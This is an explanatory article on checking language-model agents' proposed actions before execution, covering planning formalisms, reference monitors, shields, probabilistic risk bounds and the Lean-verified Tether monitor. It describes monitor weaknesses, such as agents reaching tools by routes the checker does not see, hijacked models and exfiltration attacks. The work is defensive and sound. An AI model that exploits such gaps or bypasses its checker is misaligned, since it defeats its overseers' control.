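# Checking and repairing the actions of language-model agents before execution

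## How the cycle works, step by step

A language-model agent is a program that lets a language model act in an environment step by step. The model receives a goal in words and responds with an action, typically a call to a tool, such as a database query, a payment or a command to a robot's gripper. The program carries out the action, adds the result to the model's input and requests the next action, until the model declares the task finished. Most agents follow some version of ReAct, a 2022 design in which the model alternates a written thought, an action and an observation. *VReAct* (2026), which proposes adding checks to that loop, notes that ReAct relies on one model and one prompt to choose the strategy, choose and format each action, and judge whether the result suffices. No component outside the loop can reject the model's output, so if the model decides to refund an order that the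 customer never returned, the refund goes through.

Checking before execution adds a separate program, the checker, to the system. The model only proposes an action, and the checker compares the proposal with a formal description of what is possible and permitted. The action runs only if it passes. Otherwise the proposal goes back to the model, usually with a reason, and the model tries again. Papers also call the checker a verifier, a monitor, a critic or a gate. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026), a catalogue of ways to couple language models with rules, notes that agent builders, guardrail makers and neuro-symbolic researchers often use different names for the same design. Some systems use a second language model as the checker. Such judge models are easy to deploy, but *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) points out that they are probabilistic and give no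 formal guarantee.

The check comes before the action because some actions are hard or impossible to reverse. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) adds that later checks are resource-intensive, since nobody can audit every step of a fast agent by hand, and that they can miss damage that produces no error. For example, a test still passes if it does not cover the part of a file that the agent corrupted.

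### States, actions and two grounds for refusal

A checker needs a description of the world that it can compute with, and classical planning, the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions, provides one. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) defines a task as ⟨S, A, γ, s₀, G⟩, where S is the set of states, A the set of actions, γ the transition function, s₀ the initial state and G the set of goal states. The function γ takes a state and an action and gives the next state, but it is partial, so some pairs have no value. An action a is applicable in state s exactly when γ(s, a) has a value. A plan is executable if, starting from s₀, each action is applicable in the state reached by the actions before it, and valid if it also ends in G.

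The usual way to define γ is to list each action's preconditions (the facts that must hold before it) and effects (the facts it adds and removes), rather than write out a table of all states.

An action is impossible if its precondition fails, and forbidden if γ gives a next state but a constraint rules out that state or the sequence that led to it. He and colleagues separate the two in their specifications for an airline's booking agent. Each tool has a contract that specifies what its inputs must look like, and policy rules add further constraints. For example, the agent may cancel a reservation only after a call has confirmed that the passenger has flown none of its flights, even though the booking system would carry out the cancellation either way.

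The distinction between impossible and forbidden actions matters in practice. When a checker misses an impossible action, ordinary software will often return an error, although a robot may do something worse. A forbidden action that the checker misses will be carried out. The distinction also affects repairs, because the agent can often satisfy a missing precondition by doing something else first, whereas a broken constraint may mean dropping the action.

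A proposal can also fail before either question arises if it names an unknown tool or has the wrong number of arguments, and so does not count as an action. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues treat such a call as a communication failure that the environment can reject harmlessly. In their experiments, an inapplicable action ends the whole run, on the grounds that in a deployed system it would be unsafe, illegal or physically impossible. *Contract2Tool* (2026) similarly distinguishes a tool's schema, which describes how to call it, from its contract, which describes when a call is appropriate. Most agent software already enforces the schema, but somebody has to write the contract.

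### The cycle in pseudocode

Put together, the steps look like this. R is the retry budget, the number of repairs the system allows for one step.

```
s ← initial state
trace ← empty list
while s does not satisfy the goal:
    reason ← none
    accepted ← false
    repeat at most 1 + R times, until accepted:
        text ← MODEL(goal, s, trace, reason)        // propose or repair
        a ← PARSE(text)
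        if a is ill-formed:
            reason ← "unknown action or wrong arguments"
        else if some precondition p of a is false in s:
            reason ← "unmet precondition: p"
        else if γ(s, a) or (trace + a) breaks a constraint c:
            reason ← "violates constraint: c"
        else:
            accepted ← true
    if not accepted:
        return FALLBACK(s, trace, reason)           // budget exhausted
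    result ← EXECUTE(a)
    append (a, result) to trace
    s ← UPDATE(γ(s, a), result, OBSERVE())
return trace
```

The inner loop does not affect the outside world. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, call this part of the cycle intercept, evaluate, commit. The monitor suspends the tool call, computes the state that would follow, and tests that projected state against a policy. If the projected state fails the test, the monitor discards it and returns structured feedback to the agent. If it passes, the tool runs and the projected state becomes the current state.

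The variable s is the checker's own record, which it builds from what the tools have returned so far. *Agents as Software* (2026) gives an example from customer service. After the agent fetches order 4821 and looks up the return policy, the monitor's record states that the user has logged in, that the order exists, and that the return status is "not_shipped". It also includes an open obligation to verify receipt of the returned goods before any refund. The agent then proposes a refund of 127. The precondition requires the status "received", but the record has "not_shipped", so the monitor blocks the call. The agent replans and first checks whether the return has arrived.

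After execution, the system checks whether the action did what γ predicted. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) gives each tool a second check, which reads the environment and returns true, false or unknown. "Unknown" is needed because many databases take a moment to show a change, and a checker that treated "not yet visible" as "failed" would trigger the same payment twice. The check only reads, so it is safe to repeat. He et al. abort the run when a tool's result contradicts its contract, because a wrong contract undermines every earlier check that relied on it.

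### A worked example in Blocksworld

Blocksworld is the standard toy problem of planning research. Lettered blocks stand on a table or on one another, and a hand that holds one block at a time must rearrange them. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) notes that it became a stress test for language models despite looking trivial, because a valid plan depends on keeping a consistent picture of the world over many dependent steps. In the version that *Teaching LLMs to Plan* (2025) uses, the rules for the four actions amount to the following.

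| Action | Preconditions | Facts removed | Facts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick-up(x) | clear(x), ontable(x), handempty | clear(x), ontable(x), handempty | holding(x) |
| put-down(x) | holding(x) | holding(x) | ontable(x), clear(x), handempty |
| stack(x, y) | holding(x), clear(y) | holding(x), clear(y) | on(x, y), clear(x), handempty |
| unstack(x, y) | on(x, y), clear(x), handempty | on(x, y), clear(x), handempty | holding(x), clear(y) |

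A block is clear when nothing lies on it and the hand is not holding it. Suppose block B lies on A, block C stands alone, and the goal is on(A, C). The state is a set of six facts:

s₀ = { on(B, A), ontable(A), ontable(C), clear(B), clear(C), handempty }

Any fact outside the set counts as false. The agent goes straight for the goal and proposes pick-up(A). The checker looks up the action's three preconditions in the set. It finds ontable(A) and handempty but not clear(A), so γ(s₀, pick-up(A)) is undefined. The message back to the model can be very short: *pick up A has an unmet precondition: A is clear.* The state is still s₀ because the action was not executed.

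The message states the missing fact, but the model has to work out how to make it true. B is in the way and has to be moved, so a correct repair inserts two steps before the rejected one and then completes the task.

| Step | Action | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | unstack(B, A) | holding(B), ontable(A), ontable(C), clear(A), clear(C) |
| 2 | put-down(B) | ontable(A), ontable(B), ontable(C), clear(A), clear(B), clear(C), handempty |
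| 3 | pick-up(A) | holding(A), ontable(B), ontable(C), clear(B), clear(C) |
| 4 | stack(A, C) | on(A, C), ontable(B), ontable(C), clear(A), clear(B), handempty |

The action at step 3 is the same one the checker rejected at the start. It now passes because clear(A) has been in the state since step 1.

The task might also include a constraint that B must never stand on C, say because C is fragile and B is heavy. After step 1 the hand holds B, and the agent might propose stack(B, C) to empty it. Both preconditions hold, so the move is physically possible and γ gives a next state. That state contains on(B, C), which the constraint forbids, so the checker rejects the move with a different message: *stack B on C violates the constraint that B must not stand on C.* The agent can still put B on the table, and the four-step plan is unaffected.

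### Choices that separate the systems

The pseudocode has the model propose one action at a time. It could also propose a whole plan, which the checker would simulate in its own model before the agent executes anything. *SAGE* (2026), a planner for tasks in a simulated household, accepts a plan only if every action in it passes. This check takes time proportional to the plan's length and doesn't call a language model. Checking whole plans gives a different result from checking single actions when a constraint makes the goal unreachable. Suppose a different rule replaced the one about C, and B must never touch the table. Step 1 is still possible and breaks no rule, so a checker that looks at single actions accepts it. But the goal can no longer be reached, because the hand must put B down before it can carry A to C. B can only go on A, where it keeps the hand from picking A up, or on C, where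 it covers the target. Under a step-by-step check, the agent would lift B and move it back and forth between A and C without ever reaching the goal. A whole-plan check would have rejected every proposal while B was still on A.

An agent writing a whole plan does not yet know what the tools will return, so He et al. have the model write a branching plan. In their cancellation example, the plan looks up the reservation, computes the hours since booking, and cancels if the figure is at most 24 or declines if it is more. The verifier must then show that every branch complies. It rejects this plan because no branch looks up whether the passenger has already flown. The system still checks each call at execution, since the model carrying out the plan may stray from it.

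Checkers also vary in how much they return. A bare yes or no is enough to keep a bad action from running, but the model then has to guess the fault. Checkers commonly name it. *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (2023) sorts the feedback from VAL, the standard program for validating plans, into unmet preconditions, unmet goals and illegal parameters, and translates it into ordinary English. *SAGE* returns a typed reason from a fixed list. When checking a whole plan, a checker can report the first fault or all of them. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) prints both versions for one Blocksworld plan. The short message reports only the fault at step 7, where the red block is not clear, and the full one adds faults at steps 8 and 11. Because γ gives no next state after an impossible action, anything reported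 about later steps depends on the checker's convention for continuing, and some of those faults may vanish once the model has repaired the first.

A checker can also help the agent find an acceptable action. In the catalogue by Handschuh and colleagues, the rules may admit a proposal, refuse it with a reason, or narrow it. When the system of He and colleagues blocks a call, it shows the model the remaining steps of the plan that the system verified beforehand. The most extensive help is a ready-made substitute. *AgentSpec* (2025), a language for writing rules about single agent actions, lets a rule name an action that runs in place of the offending one. The more help the checker gives, the more somebody has to write in advance, and a wrong suggestion is as much a fault in the specification as a wrong rule.

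In Blocksworld the state is complete, but elsewhere the checker often lacks a fact it needs, and designs handle this differently. *OntoAct* (2026) blocks an action when a reading contradicts one of its conditions, but not just because a reading is missing. The strict alternative is to treat an unknown precondition as false, so the agent has to take extra steps to check it first. *Look Before You Leap* lets the checker abstain. For a shell command, it confirms that the program exists, the line parses, and each option is one of the program's known options. Some of its checks are exact and never reject a good command. All the false alarms come from the others, which compare the command with an imperfect reference.

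Solko-Breslin and colleagues address uncertain facts. In their example, a classifier assigns one message a 0.45 chance of mentioning a protected client and another a 0.25 chance, and an outgoing call would draw on both. A checker that rounds each probability at a threshold of 0.5 treats both messages as harmless and allows the call. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one mentions the client is 1 − 0.55 × 0.75, or about 0.59. Without independence, it can be as high as 0.70. Their monitor computes an upper bound for the whole trace without assuming independence and compares that bound with the threshold.

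The FALLBACK line in the pseudocode covers what happens when the repair limit, R, is reached. A limit is necessary because a plain agent loop that cannot make progress does not report failure; it keeps emitting actions until something outside stops it. As *VReAct* observes, the caller then gets either a plausible answer or nothing, and cannot tell the two cases apart. The simplest fallback is to abort and report the abort. *RegenHarness* (2026), a control system for robot agents, gives each class of failure its own sequence of responses. If the robot cannot find its target, it looks again and then changes its viewpoint; if an action is unsafe, it stops safely and hands over to a person. When the budget runs out, the system must escalate or terminate, and it can bar the robot from repeating a failed action without new evidence. *AgentSpec* offers four responses to a violation: stop, ask the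 user, run a predefined action, or have the model examine and correct its own plan. Only the last is a repair as the cycle defines it, so choosing any of the others in effect sets R to zero.

Acceptance by default is the exception. In *WeVisCut* (2026), an agent that edits video, the runtime permits two rounds of repair, then leaves any remaining warnings unresolved and treats the current quality "as passing". This is sensible for video editing, since an imperfect video is better than none. It would make a safety check meaningless, because any proposal would get through if the model submitted it often enough. He and colleagues use a compromise. When the budget for repairing a plan runs out, their system proceeds with the best partly verified plan and adds warnings about the unproven rules to the model's prompt. It can do this because it still checks every individual call.

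### Notations

Specifications come in a handful of notations, and the same airline rule can serve to compare most of them.

A domain file in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, lists facts and actions with their preconditions and effects, like the Blocksworld table above. A companion file gives the objects, the initial state and the goal. PDDL is the natural choice for describing what is possible, and a validator such as VAL can check any plan by replaying it against the two files.

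Temporal logic adds words for time, such as "always", "eventually" and "until", to ordinary logic, so a formula can require an agent not to cancel until a check has confirmed that no flight was flown. Agents mostly require LTLf, the variant for finite sequences. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) counts a plan as safe when the finite trace it produces satisfies the formula.

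An automaton, a small machine that reads the trace one action at a time, can express the same rule. It starts in "unchecked", moves to "checked" after a positive answer, and moves to "violation" if a cancellation comes first. The checker then needs to store only the machine's current state, not the whole trace. Security automata and shields, two older kinds of runtime enforcement, also rely on this.

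A solver for logical formulas either finds values for a formula's variables that make it true or proves that none exist. To test a plan whose data are still unknown, the checker looks for values that would make the plan break a rule. If there are none, the plan complies whatever the tools return. In the work of He and colleagues, Dafny, an automated program verifier, does this check.

### Origins

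The vocabulary of preconditions and effects goes back to STRIPS, the planner of a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) describes each STRIPS operator by a precondition, a list of facts to delete and a list of facts to add. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) introduced a second program, PLANEX, to monitor execution. For every step of a plan, PLANEX kept a kernel, the set of facts that must hold for the rest of the plan to run and reach the goal. Before each action, it checked the kernels from last to first and carried out the step belonging to the latest kernel it could prove. In Blocksworld terms, if B had fallen off A on its own, PLANEX would have gone directly to picking up A. If an action failed and its kernel still held, PLANEX repeated the action; if no kernel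 held, it called STRIPS for a new plan. In Fikes's scenario, the robot skips a push because two boxes already stand together, then meets a closed door and replans a route through two others. PLANEX was built to catch errors caused by slipping wheels and poor camera data. The plans themselves were always executable according to the operator descriptions, because STRIPS derived them from those descriptions. A language model's proposals have no such guarantee, so the modern cycle also checks the proposed action itself.

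The idea that a program must ask permission comes from computer security. Anderson wrote *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) for the US Air Force, which wanted users with different clearances to share one computer, even though one of them might be malicious. The study describes a reference monitor that checks every access to a program, data or a device against a list of what the user may do. It sets three requirements: nobody can tamper with the mechanism, it runs on every access, and it is small enough to analyze and test completely. GCOS III, an operating system of the day, failed the second requirement because most of it ran with memory checks suspended, and at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was too large to meet the third. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972) credits the underlying concept to Lampson and to Graham and Denning. Solko-Breslin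 and colleagues adopt Anderson's model directly, and his requirements apply to agents with little change. The agent must not be able to bypass the checker to reach a tool or edit the specification, and people must be able to read all the rules, which in *SAGE* run to about 250 lines.

The check-and-repair cycle came to language models through planning research. In 2022, agents mostly learned of a mistake from the environment, after they had made it. A year later, *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) added a validator, VAL, to check plans first. GPT-4 received the rules of Blocksworld in plain English and wrote a plan, VAL tested it, and the error message went into the next prompt. In one of the paper's examples, the model's first correction moves the fault from step 1 to step 7, and its second fails to fix step 7. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Position*,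 then gave the name LLM-Modulo to the general design, in which a model generates candidates and a bank of external critics tests them.

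## What a check before execution can guarantee

The checker alone decides which proposals run, so we can prove something about an agent's behavior without knowing anything about its language model. A trace is permitted if each of its actions was applicable when it ran and the trace breaks no constraint. If the empty trace is permitted, and the system executes an action only after the checker confirms that adding it keeps the trace permitted, then every trace the system executes is permitted.

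The proof is by induction on the number of executed actions. The claim holds after zero actions by assumption. Suppose it holds after n actions, and the model proposes another. If the checker rejects the proposal, nothing runs and the trace stays the same. If the checker accepts it, the longer trace is permitted, because the checker tested for that. The claim still holds in both cases, so it holds at every later point.

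This argument holds for any model, including a poor one, one that an attacker has taken over with instructions hidden in a web page, or a program that picks actions at random. It also holds for any number of repair attempts, because the check rejects a forbidden refund every time the model submits it.

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) proves the same result for monitored programs in general. The monitor stores the sequence of actions so far, and the proof shows that this record always matches what the program has done and always satisfies the policy. Both conditions are needed, since a monitor with a wrong record would check the wrong sequence.

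A checker that refuses every action satisfies this guarantee but is useless. Ligatti and colleagues therefore add a second requirement, transparency, which means that a monitor must preserve the meaning of any run that already obeys the policy. The corresponding measure for agents is the safe success rate, which Dantas and colleagues define as the share of tasks that the agent completes correctly with a plan that satisfies the safety property. The induction does not guarantee a minimum safe success rate.

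### Four assumptions

The proof first assumes that every action passes through the checker and that nobody can tamper with it, as Anderson required of a reference monitor. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) discusses a rule that forbids a program to send messages once it has read a file. The rule works only if its author has found every way of sending a message, including those "buried deep within the bowels of the target". An agent with a command line has many such ways. For example, a rule on its email tool does not stop a script that opens its own network connection. The checker's verdicts are still correct for the actions it checks, but the trace now also contains actions it did not check.

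The guarantee also requires the checker's record of the state to be accurate. In the customer-service example, the monitor blocks a refund until the return has the status "received". If a faulty warehouse tool reports "received" for a parcel that never came, the monitor approves the refund, and every rule has worked as written. The induction then holds only for the recorded state. A wrong transition function also makes the record inaccurate. If an action has an effect that its description omits, the record is wrong after the action is first used, and later checks use that wrong record until an observation corrects it.

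The specification also has to match what people meant. If the airline allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking, but whoever wrote the rule put 24 hours before departure, the checker will correctly enforce the wrong rule. Such errors are common when a language model translates the rules from prose.

Finally, the guarantee holds only if nothing relevant changes between the check and execution. If another customer takes the last seat in between, the booking runs in a state that the checker never tested.

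### Safety and liveness

Even if all four assumptions hold, this kind of checker can enforce only some rules. The theory divides rules into safety properties and liveness properties. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, such as "The agent never pays a refund before the goods arrive." A liveness property requires that something eventually happens, such as "Every customer whose goods arrive eventually gets a refund."

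Formally, if a run violates a safety property, some finite prefix of the run already violates it, and no continuation can undo the violation. For a liveness property, every finite prefix can be extended to a run that satisfies it.

Schneider studied monitors that see only the steps a program has taken and the one it is about to take, and that can only stop the program. He proved that any policy such a monitor can enforce is a safety property. He described these monitors as security automata. For the rule against sending a message after reading a file, the automaton moves from "no file read yet" to "file read" when the program reads a file. The "file read" state has no transition for sending a message, so the monitor stops a program that tries to send one.

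When the goods have arrived but the agent has not yet paid the refund, the monitor can stop the agent or let it continue. If it stops the agent, the customer never gets the money, and the monitor has made the violation permanent. If it lets the agent continue, the agent may go on taking other permitted actions forever. The monitor can never establish that the rule is broken, because the refund could still be the next action. Schneider's example is a seller who has taken payment. An automaton can block everything the seller tries to do except deliver the service, but the seller can stop acting, and the customer will have paid for nothing.

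A deadline turns the requirement into a safety property, since missing the deadline is a definite bad event. A monitor can enforce a limit of ten execution steps by stopping the program before the eleventh, but it can't enforce a limit of ten seconds, because time keeps passing after the program stops. A partial alternative for agents is to treat "finish the task" as an action and reject it while a refund is outstanding. This prevents the agent from declaring success too early, though it may still exhaust its budget without ever issuing the refund.

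Some policies are neither safety nor liveness properties, because they cannot be judged from a single run. Whether a secret has influenced a message depends on what the message would have been if the secret had been different. Schneider notes that monitors which claim to prevent such leaks actually enforce a stricter rule, which also forbids some harmless runs.

### Monitors that edit

Ligatti and colleagues worked out what a monitor gains when it can do more than halt the program. A truncation automaton can only halt it. A suppression automaton can also drop single actions and let the program continue, as most checkers for agents do. An insertion automaton can add actions of its own, and an edit automaton can both drop and add actions.

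Their longest example is a market in which customers must pay for the apples they take, either before or after taking them. When a customer tries to take n apples before paying, the edit automaton withholds the action. If the customer's next action is to pay for n apples, the automaton releases both actions together. Otherwise, it issues a warning and halts without releasing the apples. None of the weaker automata can enforce this policy without interfering with honest customers. A truncation automaton, for instance, would have to either allow the customer to take the apples or halt before it was clear whether the customer would pay.

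Ligatti and colleagues prove that an edit automaton can enforce any property of finite runs by withholding the program's actions until the withheld sequence satisfies the policy, then releasing them all. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) extends the analysis to programs that may never end. For such programs, edit automata can enforce every reasonable "infinite renewal" property, meaning one for which an endless run is valid exactly when infinitely many of its beginnings are valid. These include all safety properties and some liveness properties.

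This is compatible with Schneider's result because it assumes the program can keep producing actions while earlier ones are withheld. A withheld action returns no result. If each valid action must go through before the program produces the next one, all four kinds of automaton enforce exactly the safety properties, as long as the program is free to attempt any sequence of actions. Ligatti and colleagues point out that interactive programs usually need this stricter timing. Language-model agents also need it for most of their calls, since an agent that looks up an order can't choose its next step without the answer. Withholding is practical for actions whose results the agent doesn't need yet, such as a batch of outgoing emails.

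Inserting actions also has limits, because the monitor must be able to perform what it inserts. For example, it cannot supply a password it doesn't have. If the customer in the market never pays, the edit automaton satisfies the policy by preventing the sale, so the customer doesn't get the apples.

### Why looking one step ahead is not enough

Safety properties raise a separate difficulty when the environment changes even while the agent does nothing. Suppose a robot is at its charging dock at the end of a corridor, with 5 units of battery. Every time step uses 1 unit of battery, whether the robot moves one cell or stands still, and the battery must never be empty away from the dock. The model's proposed actions are three moves outward.

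| Time step | Battery | Distance from dock | Battery above 0? | Battery at least equal to distance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | yes | yes |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | yes | no |

A checker that tests only the next state accepts all three moves, because the battery is not empty after any of them. After the third, the robot is three steps from the dock with power for two. Even if it turns back at once, it stops one cell short. The state at time step 3 is therefore a dead end, although it breaks no rule itself.

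The induction holds for every trace up to this point but fails at the next rejection, because the proof assumes that a rejection leaves everything unchanged. That is true of a database, but a battery keeps draining while the checker rejects one proposal after another. Schneider's example of a clock that cannot be stopped raises the same problem.

The remedy is to compute in advance the states from which the robot can remain safe. Let b be the remaining battery units and d the distance to the dock in cells. If b ≥ d, the robot can go straight home. After k steps it has b − k units left and is d − k cells away, so it still has power at every cell before the dock. If b < d, the battery is empty after b steps, when the robot is at most b cells closer and so still at least d − b cells short. The robot can therefore remain safe exactly when it starts from a state with b ≥ d.

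The checker should accept an action only if the next state lies in this set. From every state in the set, at least one action keeps the robot in the set, because a step towards home lowers b and d by one each, and at the dock the robot can stay and charge. So the checker always has an action it can accept, and the induction works again, provided that the system itself carries out the step home when the model fails to propose an acceptable action in time.

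The difference b − d is the robot's reserve. A step outward uses 2 units of it, a pause uses 1, and a step home uses none. With a reserve of 5, the robot can take two steps outward and pause once, and the checker now rejects the third step outward.

In more complicated problems, a program can find the set by elimination. It starts with all states that satisfy the rule and repeatedly deletes each state from which no action is sure to lead to a remaining state, until nothing changes. For the robot, the first round deletes the states with 1 unit of battery at distance 2 or more, the second deletes those with 2 units at distance 3 or more, and so on. The remaining states are again those with b ≥ d.

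### Shields

A checker that enforces such a set is called a shield. Shields matter most in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards by trial and error and will try dangerous actions unless prevented. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a shield before learning begins. They combine an automaton for the safety rule with another that roughly describes how the environment can behave, and treat the result as a game. In each round, the environment chooses what the agent observes, and then the agent chooses an action. The agent wins if play never reaches an unsafe state. The winning region is the set of states from which the agent can win whatever the environment does, and the shield allows only actions that are sure to keep the agent in that region.

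Their main worked example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 liters. Up to 1 liter flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 liters flow in while the inlet valve is open. The tank must neither overflow nor run dry, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear. The resulting game has 602 states. The shield derived from it blocks opening the valve when the level is above 93 liters, because at 94 liters, three seconds of inflow at 2 liters per second with no outflow would bring the tank to 100. A check that covered only the next second would allow the valve to open at 94 liters, and the valve could then not be closed in time to prevent this.

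Alshiekh and colleagues place the shield either before or after the agent's choice. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose and replaces the action if it is unsafe. The post-posed shield works with an agent that has already finished learning, and the agent needs no information about the shield. The agent can also submit a ranked list, from which the shield takes the first safe entry, which amounts to a repair without another call to the model.

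They prove that the shield enforces the rule, always leaves at least one action available, and interferes as little as possible. The last claim means that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the coarse model and everything observed so far, taking that action would make a violation possible whatever the agent did afterwards.

The guarantee holds only if the coarse model includes everything the real environment can do. If the inlet can deliver 3 liters per second, the limit of 93 is wrong. The construction counts any behavior outside the model as a win for the agent, since the shield only has to work in environments that fit the model. A very cautious model avoids this danger but makes the shield block more actions.

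Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) weaken the requirement in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They build shields for cases where each transition probability is known only to lie in some set. A policy (a rule for choosing actions) counts as safe if it satisfies a temporal-logic formula with at least a chosen probability, even under the worst values in those sets. They prove that the shield admits every safe policy and no others. If the sets come from sampling the environment, the guarantee holds with a stated confidence.

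Language-model agents rarely have such a shield, because few people can write down everything a website or a company's software might do in response to an action. Dantas and colleagues found runtime monitoring to be the most mature way of enforcing rules on these agents, but its guarantees covered only single steps or short horizons. How much this matters depends on the task. An agent that edits records can usually stop at any time without breaking a safety rule, though it may leave the job half done. An agent that controls a vehicle or has a payment due at midnight, like the robot, cannot always do so.

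### When the facts are only probable

When a classifier supplies the facts, a check can guarantee only that it allows no action whose risk of violation exceeds a chosen limit τ, not that it allows no violations. Solko-Breslin and colleagues prove this weaker guarantee for the upper bound on risk that their monitor computes. Another of their examples shows how dependence between the facts can raise the risk.

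An agent redacts a.txt, merges the result with b.txt and sends the merged file to an outside firm. A classifier estimates a 90% chance that a.txt is sensitive and a 20% chance that b.txt is. The redaction tool fails in 10% of cases. The outgoing file is sensitive if b.txt is, or if a.txt is and the redaction failed. If all three events are independent, the probability that a.txt is sensitive and the redaction failed is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the total risk is 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2, or 27.2%. But the tool may fail only on sensitive text, which raises 0.09 to 0.1, and the two ways of leaking may never occur together, in which case the total risk is 0.1 + 0.2, or 30%. A policy that blocks transfers at a risk of 30% or more would block this one if it assumed the worst case, but allow it if it assumed independence.

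To find the exact worst case, the monitor would have to assign a probability to every combination of true and false facts, making the unsafe combinations as likely as possible given the known figures. With n facts there are 2ⁿ combinations, too many to work through while an agent waits. The monitor therefore keeps only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts. It arranges these probabilities in a matrix and imposes conditions that the matrix of any real distribution must satisfy. The result is a semidefinite program, a type of optimization problem that standard solvers handle in polynomial time.

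The proof that this shortcut is sound takes a few lines. Every real distribution produces a matrix that meets all the conditions and has the same risk. The solver may also consider matrices that belong to no real distribution, but searching a larger collection can only raise the maximum. Hence

true risk ≤ exact worst case ≤ computed bound.

If the computed bound is at most τ, so is the true risk. The error can only go towards blocking too much.

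The individual probabilities still have to be right. Solko-Breslin and colleagues suggest testing each tool on labeled data and using the upper end of a confidence interval as its failure rate. Their formula would give a redaction tool with no failures in 100 trials a failure rate of about 3% at 95% confidence. They also assume that an attacker can't make the tool fail more often, which is a strong assumption for a text classifier whose input includes text written by attackers.

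In tests on recorded agent runs from two benchmarks, Intercode-NL2Bash and ATBench, with risk limits of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the monitor blocked every action whose exact worst-case risk was over the limit. Sampling under the independence assumption caught only 60% to 70% of these actions on the first benchmark and 79% to 92% on the second. All of the monitor's blocks were correct in five of the six combinations of benchmark and limit, and 98.3% were correct in the sixth.

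The perfect detection follows from the theorem, because the test compared the bound with the exact worst case and not with actual leaks. The low rate of unnecessary blocking is more informative, but it was measured under favorable conditions. The classifier probabilities were random numbers, and the test left out runs with more than 12 facts and rules in total because the exact answer would have taken too much computation.

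Assuming independence can also cause errors in the other direction. When Solko-Breslin and colleagues declared all input files positively correlated, the share of blocks that were justified fell to 60.6% under the independence assumption at the strictest limit. It stayed at 98.2% with their method, which can take the correlation into account.

The calculation averaged 221 milliseconds on the first benchmark and 303 on the second, while Praline, an earlier solver that also allows for correlation, took 1,015 and 7,227. On six larger problems about leaks in cryptographic software, Praline was faster, at 330 milliseconds against 1,927. Long traces are a harder problem than speed. If an agent merges 20 files that each have a 5% chance of being sensitive, the chance that at least one is sensitive is 64% if the files are independent, but it could be as high as 100% if no two are ever sensitive together.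 A monitor that assumes nothing about correlation therefore ends up blocking everything on a long enough task.

### A checker with machine-checked proofs

The induction also relies on the checker's code doing what its designers intended, and a policy with dozens of rules can contain gaps that nobody notices. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) address both problems in *Tether* for agents that use a command line. They wrote the policy engine in Lean 4, a programming language that is also a proof checker. The proofs are about the same definition that runs as the monitor.

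Tether attaches a label such as "public" or "sensitive" to every file and updates the labels as data moves. Suppose an agent uploads a harmless report to GitHub, copies the company's sensitive server inventory over the report, and then repeats the upload. The first and third commands are identical, so a checker that judged each command only by its text would have to treat them the same. Tether allows the first and blocks the third because the copy has made the report sensitive.

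The text of a command often doesn't show what the command will do, so Tether first runs it in a disposable layer over the file system. Tether records the requests the command makes to the operating system and translates them into 11 kinds of abstract action, such as read, copy and upload. Meanwhile, a proxy holds outgoing network traffic. If the policy permits all the actions, Tether applies the changes to the file system and releases the traffic. Otherwise it discards both.

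Sistla and colleagues proved four properties of the engine for every policy written in its language. Adding a permissive rule can't cancel a denial, no rule can override a policy marked as required, rule order doesn't matter, and a denied action leaves the labels unchanged. The last property is the rejection step of the induction. They also proved seven statements, for traces of any length, about the 24-rule policy they used in their tests. Two of these are that secret data never enters the agent's context if none was there at the start, and that secret data never leaves the local network. A language model helped write the proofs, but this doesn't make them less reliable because Lean checks every step.

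The proofs take the abstract actions as given. They don't cover the operating system, the tracing, the proxy, the translation into abstract actions, or Lean's own compiler and proof-checking core. If the translation misses a copy, the labels are wrong and the theorems hold for a trace that differs from what happened. To test the translation, Sistla and colleagues generated random chains of file operations, carried out each one by randomly chosen means, and compared the verdict with the one the intended actions should have received. They also tested the whole system against an adversarial agent. Both kinds of test exposed faults in the tracing, which the researchers fixed.

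On recorded runs from two benchmarks of coding and system-administration tasks, Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless runs, or 4.7%. Claude Code's Auto Mode, a judge model, caught 91.6% of the same attacks with a false-alarm rate of 9.7%. With Tether's policy added to its instructions, its false-alarm rate fell to 3.5%, below Tether's, but it missed 37 attacks.

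Some of Tether's false alarms arise because a monitor has to enforce a stricter rule than the real one. If a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats this as data passing between them. In 17 of the 74 false alarms, a command such as a search through the whole disk had opened secret files whose content the agent didn't need. Another 50 were for unrequested edits to protected files, which a cautious owner might want to stop anyway.

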